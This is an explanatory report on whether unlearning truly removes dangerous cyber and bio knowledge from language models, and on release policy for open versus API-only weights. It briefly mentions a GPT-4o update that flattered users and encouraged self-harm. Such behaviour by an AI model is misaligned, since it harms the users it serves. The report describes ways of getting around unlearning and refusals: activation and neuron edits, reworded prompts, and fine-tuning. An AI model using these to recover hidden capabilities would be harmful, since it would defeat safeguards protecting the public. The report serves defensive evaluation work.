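Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied 23 public versions of models that were meant to have unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. In many of them, the unlearning looked successful on the usual test. To get more information, Shone and Dunlap ignored the answer letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23, the correct text had the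 highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

This test is easy to run and needs no training, so developers have little excuse for leaving it out. It doesn't measure whether the models could help with a real attack, and Shone and Dunlap did not test that. Scoring a model that was never trained on the dangerous material would also show how many correct answers a model can pick out using only general computing knowledge.

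### Changing the internals

A stronger test changes something inside the model and checks whether the answers return. Shone and Dunlap found that the methods with the best scores on the usual test behaved like a hidden switch. When the model processed cybersecurity text, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active than before unlearning, and this noise kept the model from computing the answer properly. With gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, SimNPO and TAR, the model instead seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the final layer.

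In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. That comparison matters because copying enough of the original model back would also restore its knowledge. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), so a few dozen are about 0.01% of the total, probably too few to store all those answers.

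Another of their experiments avoids even this objection. Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations in one common direction whenever the model read a cybersecurity question. Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, which can't have taught the model the right answers because the direction was the same for every question. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, 新智元 reports.

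According to Jang and colleagues, earlier work by Łucki and colleagues (2025) also restored removed capabilities by editing models, including their activations. The forum study *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, which partly reversed unlearning by altering activations, also tested whether unlearning had merely taught the models to refuse. Among models from six unlearning methods, only one had a clear refusal signal, so a tester who searched only for refusals would have found nothing to remove in the others. Removing that signal cut the one model's refusals from 98% to 0%.

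Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the general case for such tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A prompt can affect the answer only by changing the activations, so someone who can set the activations directly can, in principle, do anything a prompt can do. The best possible tampering attack therefore gives an upper limit on what any prompt could recover, including prompts nobody has tried.

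In practice, testers never know whether they have found the best attack, so their result is only an estimate of that limit. A developer can check the estimate by holding back some prompt attacks until the tampering tests are finished. If tampering recovers 50% of the answers and no reserved prompt recovers more than 45%, the estimate has passed one check. If a reserved prompt recovers 60%, the tampering attacks were too weak.

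### Changed questions as a minimum

Prompt tests need no access to the weights, and any removal claim should at least survive them. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily changed questions and prompts bring forgotten facts back. Microsoft Research's November 2026 blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* presents the study. The researchers made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget two of TOFU's invented authors, using four methods in turn. A second AI model rewrote 40 questions about these invented authors in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third AI model scored how much each answer revealed from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

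Three of the four methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely a model's answers resemble those of a model never trained on the material to be removed. Under the changed prompts, 72.8% to 84.3% of answers counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning.

Some of these leaks were certainly real. When asked about an author's awards, one model correctly named the Prix Goncourt, which it could hardly have guessed. But the paper's main example is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never read about him might well guess from his name.

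The scoring was also lenient. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and found that the automatic verdict was right on seven. In one case, the model invented a pair of professions for the author's parents, and the wrong answer still scored 0.739. RMU had the highest leak rate, but none of its three answers in the manual check clearly revealed the fact. Gupta and colleagues don't report a leak rate for a never-trained model under the same prompts, so we can't say how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% is recovered knowledge.

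Plain translations into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of answers. That figure comes from a measure of word overlap, which could miss a correct answer in another script, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

The results varied a lot with the wording of the prompt. For negative preference optimisation, the leak rate was 47.5% when the prompt used a multiple-choice format and 87.5% when it imitated a system instruction. To account for this variation, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports the highest accuracy across a varied set of prompts. A safety case should do the same, and should also report the highest accuracy for the never-trained model on the same prompts.

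### Which tests a safety case should require

A safety case that claims removal should include at least four kinds of test besides relearning:

| Test | What it adds to relearning | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Changed questions and prompts | Finds knowledge that anyone can reach without touching the weights | Suppression that holds for every wording tried |
| Quantization and pruning | Finds knowledge without supplying new information, and covers changes that ordinary users make | Suppression that relies on large changes to large weights |
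| Probes and answer-text probabilities | Find traces that the model's chosen answers don't show | Knowledge in the weights that never reaches the activations |
| Edits to activations or neurons | Get past obstacles to fine-tuning | Suppression spread over many parts of the model, or of a kind the testers didn't look for |

Each test needs the same two controls as a relearning test: a model known to be hiding the knowledge and one never trained on it. The developer should also combine tests, for example by quantizing the model and then fine-tuning it, because an obstacle that blocks fine-tuning at full precision might not survive quantization.

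A long list of tests will produce some false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer should repeat any failed test on new questions. If the failure recurs, the removal claim is false, no matter how many other tests the model has passed.

Passing all of these tests would not prove that the knowledge was removed, because an attacker who knows the unlearning method can design an attack against it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that there is no standard benchmark for testing unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt their attacks to the unlearning method.

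Nearly all of the tests also rely on a fixed list of questions, so they could miss closely related knowledge that a model keeps after losing every fact on the list. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't in the forget set. Testers should therefore write some of their questions from material that the developer never used for unlearning, and use those questions in every test in the table.

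## How current removal methods perform

No published method seems to have passed all of these tests, and most have undergone only one or two. The evidence is strongest for the methods that come closest to training a model without the dangerous material.

### Filtering before training

If a developer filters every dangerous document out of the training data, the resulting model was never trained on the dangerous knowledge, so its relearning ratio is 1 by definition. The safety case then depends on how much training the model would need to learn that knowledge.

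*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering dangerous biology documents out of training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used an AI model to list technical terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them in the training data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

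The researchers also found that a model can score 46% on the WMDP biology quiz without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. Random guessing would score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to each answer's text. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities.

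They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, a post-training method that makes the activations for dangerous text perpendicular to their original direction. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models protected after training.

Fine-tuning on Wikitext showed more clearly what each method had done. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopedia text can't have taught the circuit-broken model much about bioweapons, so circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge. The filtered models served as the baseline never trained on the dangerous material, since they had the same design and amount of training as the circuit-broken model. Few post-training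 methods have been compared with such a baseline on a realistic subject, and even fewer by people other than their inventors.

The relearning runs were long, but the researchers tried only one learning rate and did only four runs per model. They reported the average of the four, whereas an attacker would keep the best. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which is less than 1% of what the earlier budget allowed a skilled developer for a month. The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because its list of terms came from the same documents that the researchers later used for relearning. Dangerous material that uses other terms could have passed the filter without affecting the result.

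Filtering did less well in Rathi and Radford's experiments, where filtering out whole medical documents had only a modest advantage over RMU. They measured how well the models predicted medical text in general, which is a broader target than a quiz on bioweapons, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that filtering isn't "ten times as resistant" in general. A frontier model would probably also need less data to relearn than a 6.9-billion-parameter one, since Marosi and Antal found that more capable models acquire missing knowledge from fewer tokens.

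Several AI companies say they filter their training data. A reviewer would need precise details of what they removed and how they checked the result, but *Deep Ignorance* reported in August 2025 that none of the companies had given either.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the quiz. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess from hints in the answer options.

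### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them when they appear in its prompt. To test this, the researchers had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the dangerous collection. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

This matters a great deal for an inability argument, which has to include a specific claim about what the model can't do. If the claim is that the model can't answer questions about dangerous viruses from memory, the result doesn't affect it. But a safety case is usually about whether the model can help someone cause harm, and an attacker can supply documents, such as the 5,000 in the earlier example. That attacker can get at a fact stated in one of those documents by putting the document in the prompt, without fine-tuning the model. The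 difficulty of relearning, however great, protects only against attackers who lack the right documents or who need help that the documents don't contain.

The experiment is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand, so an attacker who had the abstract wouldn't need the model. Similarly, they argue that if a model can find the dangerous information with a search tool, a person can usually find it with the same tool. A safety case needs evidence on whether a filtered model can combine several papers, identify what they leave out, or work out why an experiment failed. These tasks may depend on background knowledge that the filter removed. A developer could test this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same documents and asking questions that a non-expert couldn't answer from them. If the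 unfiltered model does much better, removal still protects against an attacker who has the relevant papers.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail the questions even when the answer was in the prompt. Suppression can therefore stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which removal alone does not, as long as nobody can change the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and also put the abstracts in the prompt, every model they tested answered the questions, whatever its defences.

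(A company that keeps its weights private could even make use of the gap. The researchers suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive papers only when it is working for a trusted user.)

### Knowledge in a removable part

A developer can leave dangerous documents in the training data and try to control where in the network their contents end up, as Anthropic did with GRAM's removable modules. One training run then produces both a full model and a model without the dangerous knowledge, so the developer could keep the full version for vetted biologists.

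Anthropic's relearning test had the right baseline, a model trained on filtered data, but it used only a small amount of malicious data. In a safety case, the developer would have to report what happens with 300 million tokens. The removal method probably also shares filtering's main weakness. If the training software doesn't recognise a document as dangerous, some of its contents could end up in the shared weights, and deleting the module wouldn't remove them. The developer also has to decide on the modules before training starts.

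### Distilling a damaged copy

For a model that has already learned the material, distillation comes closest to retraining. In the Korean experiment, the students imitated a model never trained on Korean. Developers normally don't have such a model, so Lee and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student started from random weights and relearned much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

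How well a student model resists relearning depends on how thoroughly the knowledge was removed from its teacher. On arithmetic, one method trained the teacher to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words. That teacher then got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems, the skill meant to be removed. The RMU teacher was worse on both measures, with 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning less well.

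UNDO, which stands for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, makes distillation cheaper by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights. The new starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, plus 0.06 times a random number. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or runs out of training data. With α and β both at 1, noise replaces all the old weights and the method is ordinary distillation.

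Lee and colleagues ran the same 500-step attack as in the Korean experiment, and placed UNDO on a scale between unlearning alone and filtered retraining:

resistance = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Suppose that after relearning, the unlearned model scores 80% on the forgotten task, the filtered model 30%, and the UNDO model 40%. The UNDO model's resistance to relearning is (40 − 80) / (30 − 80), or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the attacker gains nothing from the original training. This scale is more useful than most because that is what developers claim when they say knowledge has been removed.

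A higher α made the model more resistant to relearning but took more compute. For Korean, resistance rose roughly linearly with compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

That is a modest saving for a developer who has already paid for one training run. Lee and colleagues argue that UNDO's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels, since checking all the training data precisely is impractical at scale. *Deep Ignorance* weakens this argument because its filter screened a whole training set using under 1% of the training compute, though nobody knows exactly what it missed. UNDO makes most sense for a developer who already planned to distil the model to make it cheaper to run, because most of the cost is then already in the budget.

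The evidence is also much weaker for dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and tried seven kinds of relearning attack on WMDP questions. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the smaller experiments. Their explanation is plausible but remains a guess without a longer training run. They also had no Gemma model trained without the dangerous knowledge to compare with, so the WMDP result can't show that UNDO removed it.

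### Changing what relearning restores slowly

Most developers would like a removal method that needs only a little fine-tuning, but such methods usually fail. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation and a remedy.

A layer's activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. When a model reads the forget set, these points are spread widely along a few directions, which the researchers call dominant components, and very little along the rest, which they call minor components. Dominant components reflect what the texts have in common, such as topic and sentence pattern, and minor components reflect details specific to a single text. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

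The paper derives an approximate rule for the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

σ² is the spread of the activations along a direction, and c is a constant. Suppose c·σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change in the first and 5% in the second. The derivation assumes that small changes to the weights have proportional effects, which is only roughly true of real networks.

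Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the most dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that changing that part does little to reduce the loss. Developers add MCU to another method, which in these experiments was either RMU or MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of one type of layer away from their original direction. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes widely shared components from each weight update, or SAM, which looks for weights where small changes make little difference.

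The researchers used Deeb and Roger's split-facts test. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on four fifths of the questions for 100 passes, and took its best smoothed score on the remaining fifth:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out biology | Held-out cybersecurity | MMLU (biology version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without relearning | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 49.8% | 54.6% | 45.5% |
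| RMU + MCU | 48.7% | 53.9% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8% | 55.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 57.5% | 52.0% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 31.4% | 28.5% | 64.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 64.5% |

In the last row, the biology score stays close to chance after heavy retraining, and the model keeps nearly all its general ability. This result is remarkable if it holds up, because none of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested came close to it on facts from the original training.

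MCU itself deserves little of the credit, however. On its own it lowered the biology scores by about one point, while CIR lowered them by 29 points when added to MLP Breaking. MCU then took off another three. The biology set has only 144 questions, so the held-out fifth is about 29 questions, and a single question is worth more than three points. In cybersecurity, CIR did better with SAM than with MCU. The researchers also chose how many directions to subtract by comparing scores after relearning, which means that they tuned the method on the kind of attack they then reported. (CIR came from a different team, so the table does count as a small outside test of CIR.)

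A harder attack gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, and the held-out scores reached only 28.0% in biology and 28.7% in cybersecurity. This is a sensible test because it directly targets what MCU changes, although an attacker who had the original model would have no reason to use it.

The paper doesn't include a baseline model that was never trained on the removed knowledge, and its formula predicts slow recovery rather than permanent loss. It separately argues that details specific to one text can't be rebuilt from other texts, however long the attacker trains, but 100 passes over about 115 biology questions is a narrow test of that claim. It also doesn't test compression or unusual prompts. The current results would support a claim that the method makes recovery harder for an attacker with very little data.

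### Blocking the training signal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop fine-tuning from working on one subject. (They are not the team behind WMDP.) Their method uses the gates in a model's layers. A gate takes a number u and passes on

φ(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

The training signal that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 0.5 at u = 0 and about −0.05 at u = −4. If u stays at −4 whenever the model processes text about viruses, fine-tuning on virology changes that gate's weights about a tenth as fast as it would at u = 0.

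The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on sample documents and notes which gates open further as it learns. Returning to the original model, the developer trains it with an extra penalty on those gates:

L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)²

The threshold τ is negative, and the penalty is zero once u falls below it. Other terms lower the model's scores on the dangerous subject and protect its general ability.

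Li, Wang and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B with documents that the defence had not used. After 125 steps, the undefended model scored 65.4% on WMDP's biology questions, the model defended with gradient sealing scored 34.1%, and the one defended with RMU scored 34.8%. Other teams have undone RMU many times, and the 26 attacks in the TAR paper brought its score back to 64.9% on average. An attack that leaves RMU at 35% is too weak to find hidden knowledge, so surviving it is little evidence that gradient sealing works. The whole attack was only 150 steps of 16 examples at one low learning rate.

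A second experiment does have a never-trained baseline. Li, Wang and colleagues took models that had never learned about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, sealed them, and then taught them about those authors. Here the sealed model has to learn more slowly than one that simply never saw the material. They recorded how readily each model reproduced the answers, from 0 to 100, and took the highest score it reached while keeping 90% of its general ability:

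| Model | Never trained, unsealed | Never trained, sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Sealing helped the four smaller models, did not help the largest Qwen model, and apparently made the largest Llama model easier to teach. The Llama result may be an artefact, since the unsealed model could have lost too much general ability for its worst scores to count. Even so, a defence that works only on small models is not much use for frontier models. Each result comes from a single run.

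The fine-tuning attack also weakened the seal. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing cut the average slope of the chosen gates from 0.400 to 0.308 on text about the authors. Ten passes raised it back to 0.374, undoing about 72% of the change.

Even a perfect seal would leave the knowledge in the model, as in the toy model with two switches at 0, where fine-tuning fails although all the answers are intact. Sealing is designed to slow relearning, so when a developer seals a model that already has dangerous knowledge, slow relearning isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. Testers would have to edit the sealed gates directly and see whether the answers come back.

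### The results side by side

The table leaves out GRAM because it has no stated budget, and MANSU because its main tests were about compression. An asterisk marks budgets that can't be compared with the others.

| Method | Never-trained baseline | Largest relearning test | Tested by | Cost to general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | The filtered model is the baseline | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Its developers | None found |
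| Circuit breaking | Yes, the filtered models | Failed quickly, even on Wikitext | Outsiders | Minor |
| UNDO on Korean and arithmetic | Yes | 500 steps, best of several learning rates* | Its developers | Aimed to keep 95% of the teacher's performance |
| UNDO on WMDP | No | Seven kinds of attack, which it slowed* | Its developers | MMLU 4.88% lower |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | No | 100 passes over about 115 biology questions* | MCU's developers | MMLU from 65.1% to 64.5% |
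| Gradient sealing on WMDP | No | 150 steps, which RMU also survived* | Its developers | Up to 5% allowed |

Ranking the removal methods by the length of the relearning attack would be a mistake, because the attacks differed in other ways. UNDO was tested on tiny models, with 500 steps of relearning and a search over learning rates. The filtered models faced twenty times as many steps, but without that search. Training for a hundred passes over a few questions tests whether old facts return, but teaches the model hardly any new ones.

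The column on who did the testing is more worrying. TAR's developers also reported strong results, but Qi and colleagues overturned them by rerunning the same attacks with more random seeds. Nobody appears to have published a similar check of UNDO, MCU or gradient sealing.

An outside team could calculate the relearning ratio for real biology at 6.9 billion parameters fairly cheaply and with a proper baseline, because *Deep Ignorance* released its models, including an unfiltered one and filtered ones with the same design and amount of training. The team could apply each removal method to the unfiltered model, then run the same search for the best attack on the result and on a filtered model.

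## How much recoverability is acceptable for released and API-only weights

How much recovery a developer can tolerate depends on who can train or edit the model. A model that relearns virology in 35 minutes on one chip, like the one in the earlier invented example, is a poor candidate for publication. The same speed matters much less if attackers can only send the model questions through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the company's servers. A safety case should therefore state which kinds of access it covers:

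| Access | Recovery tests that apply | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Changed questions and prompts, including prompts that supply documents | Filters, monitoring, account bans, patches, withdrawal of the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus relearning within the limits of the service | The same, plus screening of training data and tests of each customer's model |
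| Stolen weights | Relearning with the thief's likely budget, white-box tests, quantization and pruning | Security before the theft, and almost nothing after it |
| Published weights | The same as for stolen weights, with the budget of the strongest actor likely to share a modified copy | Moderation by download sites, tracing of copies, and defences outside AI, such as software patches and checks on DNA orders |

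### Models behind an API

Suppression may be enough against someone who can only write prompts. That attacker can't fine-tune the model or edit its activations, and every attempt passes through the developer's systems. Say that it takes 200 attempts to find a prompt that brings the knowledge back, and that monitoring catches 2% of attempts and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that all 200 attempts go unnoticed is

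0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

The protection is weaker if somebody publishes a working prompt, because the next attacker then needs only one attempt, with a 98% chance of success. But the developer can respond by blocking that prompt or withdrawing the model. A company that keeps its weights private has a reason to add suppression even to a model that never learned the material, because such a model can still use information supplied in the prompt.

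A fine-tuning service makes relearning possible even when the weights are private, because the customer uploads training data and the company trains a copy of the model on it and hosts the result. Screening the uploads for dangerous documents is not enough, since training on school mathematics problems restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had hidden, and no filter would flag those problems. Tse and colleagues also note that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards.

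A better safeguard is to quiz each customer's model on the unlearned subject before the customer can use it. If the score has risen, the company can block the model or repeat the unlearning, because it still holds the weights. This would flag some honest customers, such as a biotechnology firm whose model has learned more biology, so staff would have to review those cases. The relearning test should match what the service allows. A limit of 10 million tokens per job doesn't cap the total if a customer can keep training the same model in further jobs.

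Theft removes all of these safeguards. Groups that can break into a well-defended AI company are probably also good at fine-tuning, so the developer should assume that the thief has a large budget. Unlearning again just before serving the model, as Li and colleagues suggested, does not affect a copy that has already been stolen.

A developer may also still have the original model from before unlearning. A thief who wants the dangerous knowledge would steal that copy and not need to relearn anything. Unlearning therefore protects against theft only if the developer deletes the original or guards it much more closely than the version in daily use. The same problem arises if the developer keeps a version that retains the knowledge for vetted biologists.

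### Published weights

A developer can't recall model weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Taking a model off a download site makes it harder to find, but existing copies still work.

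People also share the models they modify. According to the same paper, there are thousands of versions of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. So an attack on an unlearned model may need to succeed only once. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.5% chance of recovering the knowledge, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%.

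A developer that releases weights also loses the ability to monitor use, which makes misuse harder to stop and deprives the safety case of evidence. A company with an API can watch whether people are getting around its unlearning and correct its estimates, but one that has published the weights may not find out that its estimates were wrong until someone causes harm. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect sources of evidence, such as patterns of abuse on similar API models and scans of modified versions that people post publicly. Developers can also put identifying marks in the weights, but a determined attacker can remove them. Conditions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

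Hardware remains an obstacle for some people. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines published in July 2026, needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory even in its 4-bit version, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). That is too much for a home computer, but people can rent a server with enough. Thinking Machines distributes the 4-bit version itself, so a quantization test of a release like this checks a format that the developer ships.

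### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues would judge an API model by how the whole system behaves, including its refusals and monitoring. They would judge an open-weight model more strictly, by whatever a well-resourced actor could extract from it. If an unlearned open-weight model scored 26% on a dangerous-knowledge test as released and 60% after relearning, they would treat it as scoring 60%.

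They also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models, because more people can modify these models and nobody can monitor their use. They base the lower threshold on what the model can do as released, so a developer who has already measured what attackers can extract should avoid counting tampering twice. The loss of monitoring is still a separate reason for a stricter limit.

The framework sorts models into three zones. The last column below applies them to unlearning, which the framework itself does not do:

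| Zone | Decision | An unlearned model that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, since the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions | The capability stays below the limit after relearning |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage access, for example through an API or for vetted researchers only | Relearning restores a worrying capability, but controls on access can contain it |
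| Red | Suspend release until a new evaluation | Relearning takes the model across a red line, such as one for biological threats |

The framework sets no numerical limit for any zone. Developers are supposed to weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. This has a real advantage over a fixed score, because a cyber capability is more dangerous in a country that takes months to patch its software than in one that takes days. But two reviewers could look at the same relearning curve, place the model in different zones, and have no way to settle the disagreement. The framework accepts that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. (Z.AI also publishes models of the kind it covers, so it helped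 to write the standard for judging its own releases.)

Tse and colleagues want developers to report that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for released models than for API-only models. If the estimate for a released model could be wrong by a factor of ten, a result just below the limit should count as a failure.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had a chance to apply this kind of thinking in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners would have access. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on the download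 site Hugging Face on 28 August.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying a release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. OpenAI had already withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

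Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only citation for this is the company's statement of 14 August, which came out two weeks before the weights did and so can't show what happened in between.

The delay was plausibly useful because it gave open-source maintainers some time to fix vulnerabilities before everyone got the model. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 of them in 269 projects. The delay did much less to change what attackers could extract from the weights. Z.AI added safeguards that refuse malicious requests, but fine-tuning removes refusals easily, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after publication. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require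 organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting vulnerabilities.

A staged release helps most when defenders can make progress between the stages. Software maintainers can fix many bugs in two weeks, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. A short delay would therefore do little more than postpone the risk from a model with recoverable knowledge of dangerous viruses.

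### Three possible standards

A developer who wants a definite limit could require the unlearned model to be no easier to teach dangerous knowledge than a model never trained on the dangerous data. This parity standard measures exactly what that data contributed, and it stays valid as computing gets cheaper. It needs some tolerance for chance, so a developer might, for example, require 95% confidence that the relearning ratio is at least 0.8.

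The main objection is that parity doesn't guarantee safety, since the never-trained model in the earlier example needed only 5.8 hours on one chip to learn the dangerous material. The standard can also be too strict, because a suppressed model fails it even if recovery would cost far more than any plausible attacker could spend.

Another possible limit is an absolute minimum on the compute needed to recover the knowledge, such as 100,000 GPU-hours. This is closer to what the public cares about, because it concerns what attackers can do, regardless of why they can do it. It also lets a regulator compare models that rely on different methods without asking for a second training run.

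A recovery cost that deters one attacker may not deter a group. If recovery costs $1 million and 10,000 people use the modified copy, the cost averages $100 per person, and whoever paid may share the copy for free. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Any recovery cost used in a safety case would also need a large margin and an end date, like any attack budget.

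The third option is to allow a release if it adds no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can already download an equally dangerous one, and it deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle, but say most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

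The comparison has to cover skills as well as facts. An older open model might answer virology questions as well as a new one but be much worse at planning an experiment. If the developer compares only quiz scores, the new model seems to add nothing, even though an attacker would get far more help from it. The standard also weakens the incentive to remove dangerous knowledge, because a developer who leaves it in can point to a competitor who did the same.

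For published weights, the decision should rest on the absolute resources an attacker needs to recover the knowledge, since this is the only one of the three criteria that limits what an attacker can do. A developer should still test for parity, because finding it makes a high measured resource requirement easier to believe. The comparison with existing models makes most sense as a reason for an exception, which the developer would have to justify by testing specific models that attackers can already get.

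### Inkling and the moving baseline

Thinking Machines used the third standard for Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) explains that Inkling and its smaller version were not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether their weights would add "material incremental risk" to that from existing open-weight models. It tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge and could use it, and fine-tuned them to estimate the worst case. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research on loss of control. The company concluded that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

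Thinking Machines wrote that finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is important but not sufficient. Besides comparing scores, it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising the model, could make an existing capability easier to use.

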